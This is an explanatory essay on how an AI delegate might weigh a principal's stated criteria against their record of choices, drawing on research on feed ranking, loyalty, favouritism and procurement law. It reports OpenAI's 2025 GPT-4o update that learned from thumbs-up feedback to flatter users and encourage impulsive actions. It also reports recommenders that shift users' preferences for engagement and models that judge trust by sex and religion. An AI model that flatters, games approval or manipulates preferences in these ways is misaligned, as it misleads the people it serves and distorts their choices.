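| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
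| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred the ranked feed. When asked, people preferred it only very slightly overall, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets. The audit therefore shows a modest gap between behaviour and stated preferences, concentrated in politics, where the ranking favoured anger most strongly. It doesn't show that people disliked what the ranking chose for them in general.

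A later study of the same platform, now called X, suggests how such a gap arises. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. People often reply to posts because they disagree. Ziv Epstein says in 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that replies are only a fraction of engagement, but that the algorithm seems to learn more from them than from more common kinds. Replying angrily to a post therefore brings the user more posts like it. Likewise, if the owner sent one roofer 60 emails, most of them might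 be complaints about a leak.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. The interviewees blamed algorithms that rewarded engagement. But the researchers had measured their behaviour on a mock feed, so a platform's ranking cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also chose these people because they showed this gap, so the interviews cannot show how common it is.

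### What happened when the ranking followed the statements

Milli and colleagues also simulated the opposite policy, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the 20 or so tweets a person had rated 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, and made readers happier.

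When tweets were ranked by what readers said they wanted, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side.

Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook when they studied race and religion instead of politics. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference rather than a reflex. If so, asking people to reflect will correct some leanings and confirm others, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will correct or confirm an owner's leaning towards acquaintances.

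The shift towards the reader's own side may have been avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to opponents, the feed became much less hostile and the shift did not occur. The tie-break required a judgment about hostility that the users had not made. The analysis was exploratory and had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions of posts might have found civil ones from the other side.

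### When sensible choices still mislead

Following behaviour can serve people badly even when they don't act on impulse, because a choice shows which option someone took but not how much they gained from it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar study a platform whose users always pick the best option on offer in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). On each visit the platform suggests two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few users and −1 to the rest, with an average of zero.

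If few enough users love niche items, a platform gets the most engagement by never suggesting them. When two popular items are on offer, a user already takes one about 84% of the time, so even a perfect suggestion could raise engagement by only 16 percentage points. The benefit to the user has no such limit. If one user in ten loves the niche items, each item is worth 9 to those users, but a platform maximizing engagement will never find out who they are.

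Besbes and colleagues tested a policy that starts with one item of each kind and returns to popular items if the user's choices suggest no taste for niche ones. For a platform that values future visits almost as much as the present one, this reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised users' benefit by 53.4%. Even for a platform that values only the present visit, users' benefit rose by 29.3%, although engagement fell by 10.6%. These figures come from a simplified model, but the reasoning behind them does not depend on users being impulsive or platforms being greedy.

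The owner's files have the same limitation. They record one win for a contractor whether the work was barely adequate or superb. If the delegate always follows the known-bidder rule, the files will never show how unfamiliar contractors perform, which is the evidence that could overturn the rule. The delegate could get some of that evidence by trying an unfamiliar contractor on a small job, if the mandate allows it.

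A user who notices that a system has misread them can try to correct it by behaving differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what this takes. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides reflectively whether to accept a suggestion, but impulsively how long to keep listening. In this example, the listener plays an average of ten songs after accepting a suggestion of the singer, and two after accepting calm music. A system that maximises listening will keep suggesting the singer unless the listener accepts those suggestions less than a fifth of the time.

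Each time listeners refuse a recommendation, they also miss some music they would have enjoyed. Shirali shows that the effort is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and that the required horizon can be long. People with shorter horizons end up adapting to the system. A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this", can greatly reduce the burden. If a delegate learned only from awards, its owner would have to turn down acquaintances repeatedly to show that the old habit was over. The owner could instead tell the delegate in one sentence, but this helps only if the delegate gives that sentence more weight than another entry in the files.

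### Systems that change the preferences they measure

So far, the user's preferences have stayed fixed while the system tried to learn them. But some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that this gives a system trained to maximise long-run engagement an incentive to move people towards those preferences. In their simulation, such a system made users' tastes converge on a single point. A system that maximised only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

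Carroll and colleagues propose that designers predict these shifts before releasing a system and compare them with shifts they consider safe, such as those that random recommendations would cause. In their simulation, a system penalised for straying too far from the safe shifts still produced engagement. Because the users were simulated, the results demonstrate the incentive but not how strongly it affects real people.

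Ashton and Franklin object that this penalises changes people welcome. Someone may be delighted that a recommender has given them a taste for opera. The system would need information about which preferences people want to have in order to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing users what the system has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and asking whether the inference is right. If the user says no, the system would treat the viewing as an anomaly rather than a new taste.

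In a field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. Of those who switched, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

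Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had started following while it was on. The feed had therefore shaped part of a list that could be mistaken for a record of deliberate choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the same influence complicates their Twitter audit, because its chronological baseline depended on whom people followed.

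A delegate could distort the owner's record within a year. Each contract it awards to a known roofer makes that roofer better known. If the award is then filed as the owner's choice, the record will contain more evidence for the known-bidder rule than the owner's own choices provide. The delegate should label its own awards and exclude them whenever it tests what the owner prefers.

### Surveys and plain-language controls

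Platforms have begun to ask people more directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the most detailed results. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Of the videos that Facebook's earlier rules had identified as matching a viewer's interests, viewers said only 48.3% did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this share to 63.2%.

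Facebook then used the model's predictions to promote some videos and demote others. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These results fit Besbes and colleagues' argument that a platform can serve users better with little loss of engagement. But the survey asked only about interest, and a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up later than they meant to stay.

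Other controls let people describe what they want in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced a page that summarises the topics the system has inferred a user cares about and lets the user type in topics to see more or less of. By June 2026 the page covered the whole app. The announcement does not include measurements of whether users were happier with the result.

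Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a similar tool for Threads. A user might ask for more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a series they haven't finished. A request lasts three days, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, adds that engaging with a lot of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. After three days, the feed therefore depends on what users engage with rather than what they asked for.

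Researchers have tested controls that give users' stated values more influence over what they see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users put weights on values and software re-ranked their feeds to match. The owner's delegate would apply the weights of 50, 30 and 20 in much the same way. Users could build feeds that reflected their values, and these differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

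Describing a feed from scratch is harder. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. An AI then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and awkward cases, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. The others revised their descriptions alone, with similar guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their own description and 23% had no preference. Those who worked alone split almost evenly between their first and second feeds, so a second attempt was not enough by itself.

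The interviews about feeds covered what the AI was going to build, while the interviews that Su and colleagues studied were general. A delegate that wants a better instruction should ask the owner about bids.

### A chatbot trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar mistake with an assistant. Companies train chatbots with *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely in future. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

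The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes and the feedback from the buttons together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

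Pressing thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a video, because the user is judging the answer. But they judge it immediately, before anyone can know whether the advice was good. Collecting opinions instead of clicks therefore doesn't solve the problem if people give those opinions when flattery works best.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went with the users' approval. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the user tests look good.

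A delegate that learned from the owner's approvals could go wrong in the same way. If the owner approves acquaintances without question but asks about strangers, a delegate that aims for approval will learn to propose acquaintances. Its approval rate would rise, and people might take this as a sign that it was improving.

### How a delegate differs from a feed

Platforms earn money from attention, and an owner's delegate normally has no such interest. Their history is therefore limited evidence about delegates, because nobody knows how much of the harm comes from commercial aims and how much from misreading users. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, even a platform designed only to make its users happy goes wrong. A delegate's supplier may also have aims of its own. Shirali gives the example of a chatbot whose maker charges for each exchange, and so gains from long conversations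 with an engineer who wants a quick answer.

The choices also differ, since a click takes a second and costs nothing, whereas choosing a contractor may take days and commits real money. The theory of the impulsive system therefore applies less to the owner's tenders than to an evening of videos, except for tenders the owner settled in five minutes. Discounting the owner's whole record because people regret their scrolling would be a mistake.

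However, a delegate's errors are harder to detect and undo than a platform's. A user can swipe past a badly matched video, and the platform can detect problems through thousands of survey answers a day and tests on millions of people. The owner's delegate has only 20 tenders and one principal, so it could never detect a 5% improvement in the owner's satisfaction, and a signed contract is hard to take back.

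The delegate instead has access to the principal and to the results. A platform cannot ask users about every item it shows them, but an owner who awards a few contracts a year can answer a question about each one. The firm will also find out whether the roof leaks, while platforms seldom learn whether their content did a user any good.

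## When personal trust or loyalty drives the choice

The delegate cannot tell from the record alone why the owner keeps choosing acquaintances. When the reason is personal, the delegate needs to distinguish trust from loyalty, and both from a tendency the owner would rather not have.

### Three readings of the same record

The owner may be treating acquaintance as *information*. They have watched the known bidder finish jobs on time and come back to fix mistakes, and know nothing comparable about the stranger. The owner may instead value *loyalty* in itself, because the bidder helped the firm through a bad year or because the owner wants a working relationship to last. Or the choice may reflect *favouritism*, meaning a leaning the owner would disown if they noticed it. Each explanation predicts a different response to new facts.

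| Reading | A fact that should change the choice | A fact that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The stranger's work proves just as reliable | The acquaintance is short of work |
| Loyalty | The acquaintance has cheated the owner, or does not want the job | The stranger's roofs last slightly longer |
| Favouritism | The owner sees that better bids from strangers keep losing | The acquaintance is an especially old friend |

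Suppose the acquaintance bids $44,000 and the stranger $40,000 for the same roof, and a botched job would cost the firm $50,000. The owner puts the chance of a botched job at 5% with the acquaintance and 15% with the stranger. Hiring the acquaintance reduces the expected loss by $5,000, which justifies paying $4,000 more. The delegate then tracks down ten of the stranger's former customers, and the owner lowers the estimate for the stranger to 6%. The acquaintance's greater reliability is now worth only $500, so an owner who cared only about price and reliability should switch.

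A loyal owner might not. Hiring the acquaintance would cost this owner $3,500 more than it saved, which is roughly the price of loyalty in this tender. The owner may be happy to pay that, or may be willing to pay only up to $1,000 for loyalty. The old tenders could help show the limit, but only if some acquaintances had bid much more than the strangers.

An owner can also pay the roofer extra out of loyalty for different reasons, such as to repay a past favour or to be able to call on them in future. If the roofer is about to retire, only the first reason still applies, and an owner with that reason may feel that this is the last chance to repay the favour.

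With favouritism, the decisive fact is about the owner rather than the bidders, so it calls for a list of the strangers who lost with better bids, not a reference from a former customer. An owner can also have different reasons for favouring different bidders. They may trust one roofer's work, feel indebted to a second and keep choosing a third out of habit, so a single "known bidder" column may combine three reasons that call for different treatment.

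### Why a principal may want relationships to count

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen attacked the common assumption in economics that people choose whatever they expect to be best for themselves. He distinguished sympathy from *commitment*. If hearing about the torture of others makes someone ill, and they act to stop it, they are acting from sympathy, because they feel better when it stops. If it doesn't make them feel worse, but they act to stop it because they think it is wrong, they are acting from commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another they could have had.

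An owner could therefore give the roofer the job while expecting a slightly worse roof and no pleasure from doing so. A delegate that assumed the owner always chooses what they think will benefit them would either conclude that the owner overrated the roofer or correct the choice as a mistake. On Sen's account, both responses would be wrong, because the owner made the choice deliberately.

Many people think they owe more to those close to them. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2019) surveyed about 15,000 people in seven countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $100 between a random person from their own country and someone from a particular group, such as a neighbour, colleague or family friend. They also divided 100 "trust points" between such people to show whom they trusted more. Respondents varied widely in how evenly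 they treated those near and far. Enke and colleagues stress that people who favour those close to them are as generous and trusting overall as others, but distribute their generosity and trust differently. A delegate that treated all favour towards acquaintances as bias would impose one side of this disagreement on everybody.

Relationships can also be worth a lot of money. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) studied Kenyan growers who sell roses to foreign wholesalers. A grower can sell at the Dutch auctions, where anyone may buy, or directly to a regular buyer at a price usually fixed for the season. Courts can do little to enforce direct deals because roses wilt. A buyer can refuse to pay and say the roses arrived in bad condition, and the grower can always claim otherwise. Of 74 growers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer.

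Macchiavello and Morjaria measured what a relationship is worth by the temptation it survives. Suppose the two have agreed on q roses at a price of w each, while the auction price is p. Then:

buyer's gain from refusing to pay = w × q

grower's gain from selling at auction instead = (p − w) × q

sum of the two temptations = p × q

If neither partner cheats, the future of the relationship must be worth at least p × q to the two partners together. The temptation to cheat usually peaks around holidays such as Valentine's Day. Across 189 relationships, the peak averaged 384% of a normal week's trade, so the typical relationship was worth at least that much. Within the same relationship, a 10% rise in the number of past shipments was associated with a rise of about 6% in its value.

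In January 2008, violence after a disputed election kept about half of the workers away from farms in the affected regions, and growers there had too few roses to supply everyone. Their auction sales fell by about 50%, but their deliveries to regular buyers fell by only about 16%, even though most of those buyers were paying less than the auction price. Similarly, an owner who has used the same roofer for years may be counting on priority after a storm, when many roofs need repair at once. A comparison of price, quality and delivery time would not include that priority, and a delegate that gave the next three jobs to cheaper roofers the owner has never used could lose it without noticing.

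However, the growers' reliability during the violence rose with the number of past shipments to a buyer up to about 500, then declined. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain that a long-standing buyer has already formed a firm opinion of the grower, so one missed delivery does little harm to the grower's reputation. Their evidence supports trusting a supplier who is still building a reputation with the buyer more than trusting the one the buyer has known longest.

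Trust may also be worth paying for when the trusted person performs no better than anyone else. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, set out to explain why investors pay fund managers and advisers who, after fees, do worse than the market. Estimates they cite put the shortfall of the average US mutual fund at about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. In their theory, people are too nervous to take risks alone, and a manager they trust calms them. An investor's satisfaction is:

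u = E(c) − (a/2) × Var(c)

E(c) is the wealth the investor expects to end up with, Var(c) measures how uncertain that wealth is, and a is the investor's anxiety about that uncertainty with the most trusted manager. With a less trusted manager, the anxiety rises to a/τ, where τ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose shares are expected to earn 6% more than a bank account. The trusted manager charges 2% and a less trusted one charges 1%, and τ is 0.5, so the investor is twice as anxious with the cheaper manager. If the investor would put 40% of their savings into shares with the trusted manager, the formula implies that they would put in only 25% with the other. The expected gain is then 1.6% of their savings (40% of 4%) with the trusted manager and 1.25% (25% of 5%) with the cheaper one. The investor expects to gain more despite the higher fee because they invest more. Similarly, an owner who has put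 off repairing a roof for years rather than let a stranger do it might go ahead if someone familiar does the work.

Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, found some support for the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants took substantially more risk with a manager who had returned more money to others in an earlier game, even when that manager charged more.

But Gennaioli and colleagues describe how trust can be exploited. In their model, trust does not depend on past performance, and it can come from advertising or schmoozing as easily as from experience. Trusted managers also have a reason to pander. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, a manager who thought technology stocks were overpriced could earn more by selling them to eager clients than by talking those clients out of buying. An owner gets real comfort from a familiar roofer, but would feel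 it even if the roofer kept recommending repairs the building did not need.

### Evidence that personal judgment makes choices worse

When an owner says "I know this one is good", the claim can be checked against later results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) did this in *Discretion in Hiring* for recruiters at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. Turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by just over 25%.

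A recruiter might overrule the test for a good reason or a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues write the recruiter's satisfaction with a hire as:

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, and k is the weight the recruiter gives to b. The recruiter also has private evidence about a, perhaps from an interview. Recruiters will often overrule the test if they have good private evidence or a high k. But if good evidence were the only reason, recruiters who overruled the test more often would end up with better workers.

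Recruiters who overrode applicants' ratings ended up with worse hires. An exception meant hiring someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, and across 445 recruiters this happened about 22% as often as it could have. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. Some applicants who had been passed over got jobs at the same firms later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Applicants rated green (the top rating) or yellow (the middle one) who were passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red had. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. At the firms that measured output per hour, there was no sign that people hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

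The data do not show who received job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green candidate declined. The results cannot distinguish favouritism from honest overconfidence. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, and an owner who visits the site every day has better private evidence than a recruiter who has only half an hour and a CV to go on.

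*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018) studies the personal connections of 456 governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, appointed governors at his own discretion. A governor counted as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or had gone to the same elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years and governors normally served for six, so a governor could gain or lose a connection when the minister changed, while he stayed in the same colony.

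Governors connected to the minister got posts that paid 10% more. A governor also raised 4% less revenue in years when he was connected, partly because he granted more exemptions from trade taxes. Both differences disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. The connection itself seems to have changed how he did the job, since the revenue comparison is of the same man in the same post, which rules out lack of talent as the explanation. A roofer who knows that the owner will never hire anyone else has a similar reason to work less hard, which fits the slackening that Macchiavello and Morjaria found in the oldest relationships between rose sellers and buyers.

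### Criteria that bend to fit the favourite

If the delegate shows the owner the pattern, the owner may sincerely explain it away. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some read about an applicant who was streetwise but had little formal education, and others read about one who was well educated but not streetwise. People judged the applicants' strengths accurately but decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had. When people had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

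This finding makes the owner's weights of 50, 30 and 20 useful even if they predict old choices poorly. The owner set them before the new bids arrived, so he or she could not have shaped them to suit a friend's bid. If the delegate instead showed the owner both bids before asking what mattered, an owner whose friend was slow but careful might come to believe that quality had always mattered most. Reasons noted in old tender files need the same caution, because someone may have written them after the winner was known.

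People can also make a trade-off without acknowledging it. Eugene Caruso, Dobromir Rahnev and Mahzarin Banaji (2009) used conjoint analysis, a survey method from market research, to look for hidden discrimination. Participants picked teammates for a quiz or chose between jobs. Their choices showed that they would accept a less intelligent teammate to have a thinner one, and a lower salary to have a male boss. They had not reported that weight or sex mattered that much to them.

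An owner may fail to acknowledge a factor that drives their choices without rejecting it. Few people would defend choosing a quiz partner by weight, but an owner who had never noticed that they favoured acquaintances might look at the list and readily endorse that preference. The experiments do not establish that every factor missing from an owner's list is shameful.

### How both sets of findings can be right

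Rose buyers seem to gain from long relationships, while colonies lost revenue through personal connections. Both findings can hold if the effect of knowing someone varies, and a study of the Royal Navy suggests that it does. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu examined more than 5,800 naval officers promoted between 1690 and 1849. Officers with family ties to the top of the hierarchy did better in battle than those without. The admirals who made the promotions differed considerably, so their freedom to choose produced both good and bad patronage.

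Admirals may have known more about their relatives, and their relatives may also have had more to offer. In *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu report that sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers did, even when the patron who could have helped them had died. Those sons could no longer get good assignments from that patron, so they had probably learned something at home.

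Private knowledge helps most when nothing better is available. A wholesaler who has received 300 shipments from a grower knows things about that grower that no certificate records. The recruiters were setting their impressions against a test based on the later performance of many workers. The owner's knowledge of a roofer is more like the wholesaler's after six jobs, but more like the recruiters' if the owner knows the roofer only from the golf club.

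It also matters whether the person choosing suffers from a bad choice. If a trusted grower fails to deliver, the wholesaler has no roses to sell on Valentine's Day. When a well-connected governor let the settlers off their taxes, the colony went without roads, but the minister who had appointed him lost little. A grower could also lose a customer by failing to deliver, while a governor with a friend in office was fairly safe until his term ended.

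The most useful evidence a delegate could find in the files is that the owner stopped hiring an acquaintance after a bad job. An owner who drops people when they fail is probably using acquaintance to judge reliability, and contractors who know this have a reason to keep up their standards. If acquaintances still win work after botching several jobs, reliability is a poor explanation, and only loyalty or favouritism remains.

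The studies also measured success differently. Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed, and Xu judged governors largely by revenue, because the firms and the Colonial Office wanted those outcomes. Neither result could show that loyalty is a mistake for someone who values it and bears the consequences personally. An owner who accepts a slightly worse roof for the sake of an old friend, for example, already expects the roof to be slightly worse.

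### Party loyalty and delegates that vote

Developers often build voting delegates from surveys of a person's views on issues. The delegate compares those views with a ballot question or a candidate's platform and picks the closest match. Many people don't vote for the closest match. A voter might support a higher minimum wage in every survey and still vote for a party that opposes it, just as the owner lists three criteria and then picks an acquaintance.

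Party loyalty can also change the survey answers. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used the fact that Donald Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Around the start of Trump's first term, they asked Americans about ten policies. They told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and didn't mention him to the rest. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was Trump's. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

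The experiment measured opinions rather than votes, and it concerned one unusual leader. But it means a delegate cannot treat issue answers as fixed criteria that are separate from party influence. A Republican's recorded view on the minimum wage might depend on whether the question mentioned Trump. The delegate should therefore keep each question's wording with its answer, and be wary of applying an answer given without a party cue to a vote in which the parties have taken sides.

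The three readings also apply to political parties. A voter with no time to study a bill on water rights may follow the party because its judgment has usually matched their own. That voter should change their vote if they learn that the party has misdescribed the bill. Another may value standing with a movement and accept some policies they dislike in order to belong. A third may believe that they judge each proposal on its merits, and be embarrassed to learn that they would have supported the opposite proposal from the same politician.

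Voters who seem loyal to a party may instead be applying a criterion that the survey left out. Enke and colleagues found that people who favour those close to them tend to oppose welfare spending and support the military, but that the pattern often reversed when the questions were more specific. Conservatives with this preference were as likely as liberals to support redistribution if the money stayed in the community that had raised it. People who treat strangers and those close to them alike were more likely than the first group to support military spending on humanitarian missions. If a survey question about "welfare" doesn't specify who receives it, a voter with consistent views could appear to be just following a party.

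Language models may also misjudge how strong a person's partisanship is. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026), models played Americans sharing money with a supporter of their own party or the other one. In the original experiment, published in 2015, Republicans gave fellow Republicans an average of 0.65 more than they gave Democrats. When three models had only a list of facts about each person, including their party, the difference was 0.15 to 0.26. With a long life story for each person, the difference rose to between 0.58 and 0.73. The same lists did not consistently understate Democrats' favouritism. The study compared group averages in money games, so it does not show how well a model would predict one person's vote, but it suggests that adding "Republican" to a profile may not convey what the party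 means to that person.

### When the delegate judges trustworthiness itself

A delegate might try to avoid the problem by using emails, references and reviews to decide for itself which contractors deserve trust. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how people and models make such judgments. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google and asked 1,000 people the same kinds of questions. The scenarios involved rating a senior manager, lending to a business owner, donating to the founder of a charity, travelling with a guide and leaving children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness and integrity, as well as age, sex and religion.

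People and models both generally trusted competent and honest people more, but the models reacted more strongly. Describing a manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings of the manager's competence by an average of 3.58 points, and people's by 1.57. The models also treated competence, kindness and honesty as fairly separate, while people tended to form one overall impression, so that someone who seemed competent also seemed kinder and more honest. In the donation scenario, these three qualities and the demographic details explained almost none of the variation in what people gave.

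Some of this contrast comes from the study's design. Lerman and Dover ran each model many times on each description, but each human answer came from a different person with different habits and means. A group of 1,000 people will look less consistent than one model even if each person is perfectly consistent.

The models' use of demographic details is more troubling. In the loan scenario, most of them recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman. Depending on the model, a Jewish applicant got about $2,000 to $14,000 more than a Christian one. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, notes that these differences appeared when every other detail was identical. The effects were weaker and less consistent in people. The models also differed from one another in how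 closely kindness correlated with loan size, from 0.41 for one Google model to 0.02 for one of OpenAI's.

None of the scenarios involved someone the decision-maker already knew, so the study does not test how a model would treat the owner's old roofer. But it shows that a model's estimate of trustworthiness cannot replace the owner's trust. The owner may trust the roofer because of six finished roofs, whereas the delegate would judge people by how they come across in writing, and its judgment might shift with a first name or a change of supplier. If the delegate has to assess reliability, it would do better to count late deliveries and repaired leaks, and to leave names and personal details out of the model's input.

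### When the criteria bind the principal too

Unlike an owner, a purchasing manager who pays more to hire a friend is spending someone else's money. The manager may be the delegate's principal, in that they give it instructions, but they also work under a mandate from the firm. If the firm has told its managers to score bids using weights of 50, 30 and 20, a manager's record of choosing acquaintances is no evidence that the firm wants acquaintances chosen. The manager may have been breaking the rules, in which case a delegate that learned the habit would break them faster.

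Company law generally requires directors to avoid or disclose conflicts between their personal interests and the company's, and many firms require the same of purchasing staff. Loyalty to a supplier can still be legitimate if the firm makes it one of its stated criteria. For example, a board might decide that keeping a reliable local roofer in business is worth paying 5% more.

Public bodies have less freedom. European Union law requires public buyers to treat bidders equally and, for most larger contracts, to publish their award criteria in advance, normally with the weight of each. A town that announced weights of 50, 30 and 20 could not let its delegate add a bonus for bidders the mayor knows, even if the bonus accurately predicted the mayor's choices. Other bidders have spent time and money relying on the published weights. Private owners can take on similar duties. Canadian courts, for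 example, may find that a formal call for tenders implies an obligation to treat bidders fairly.

These rules mostly allow trust to count as information if it takes a form others can check. On a public scoring sheet, an evaluator can't give a roofer points because they've known her for years. They can give her points for completing six comparable roofs, none more than two days late, if the published criteria cover past performance and a stranger can earn the same points with six roofs built for someone else.

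Anti-discrimination law limits private owners as well. A US statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, including private ones. Preferring acquaintances is not in itself racial discrimination. But if the owner turns down strangers of one race and gives strangers of another a chance, a delegate that reproduces the pattern may be carrying out unlawful discrimination, even if no one mentioned race. American employment law can also prohibit a hiring practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job. A rule of hiring people whom current staff know could have that effect in a firm whose staff all come from one community.

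In such cases it does not matter whether the owner would endorse the pattern on reflection. Endorsement can distinguish loyalty from favouritism, because that distinction depends on what the owner values, but the owner cannot waive a right that belongs to the rejected bidder. A delegate therefore has to check what the law and the principal's superiors allow before it asks whether the pattern reflects loyalty or favouritism.

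Whether a principal may vote out of loyalty depends on their position. A citizen casting a secret ballot answers to nobody for it, and may vote out of loyalty to a party, a town or a grandfather's union. A pension trustee voting the fund's shares has to act in the interests of its members, and could not properly instruct a delegate to back a company's chairman out of friendship. Elected representatives fall somewhere in between. Voters often choose them partly for their party, so party loyalty may be part of what they promised, but voters did not elect them to favor a brother-in-law's road-building business.

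## Deciding whether to follow the statement or the record

Suppose the stranger's new bid scores 82 points on the owner's stated weights and the acquaintance's scores 74. The record suggests that the owner would have hired the acquaintance anyway. The delegate has to decide whether to award the job by the weights or by the record.

Much depends on whether the delegate would be *filling in* or *overriding* the instruction. Filling in means using the record to make a choice the instruction doesn't settle. If both bids scored 78, for example, the delegate could choose between them based on the owner's past choices. Overriding means using the record to go against the instruction, as the delegate would by hiring the acquaintance, whose bid scored 74, over the bidder who scored 82.

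The owner's three weights add up to 100%, so any weight for acquaintance has to come out of price, quality or delivery time. That changes the instruction rather than filling it in, even though the instruction never mentions acquaintance. If the owner had written only "consider price, quality and delivery time", the delegate would have had more to fill in. A rough test is whether someone who had read only the instruction and the two bids would be surprised by the award.

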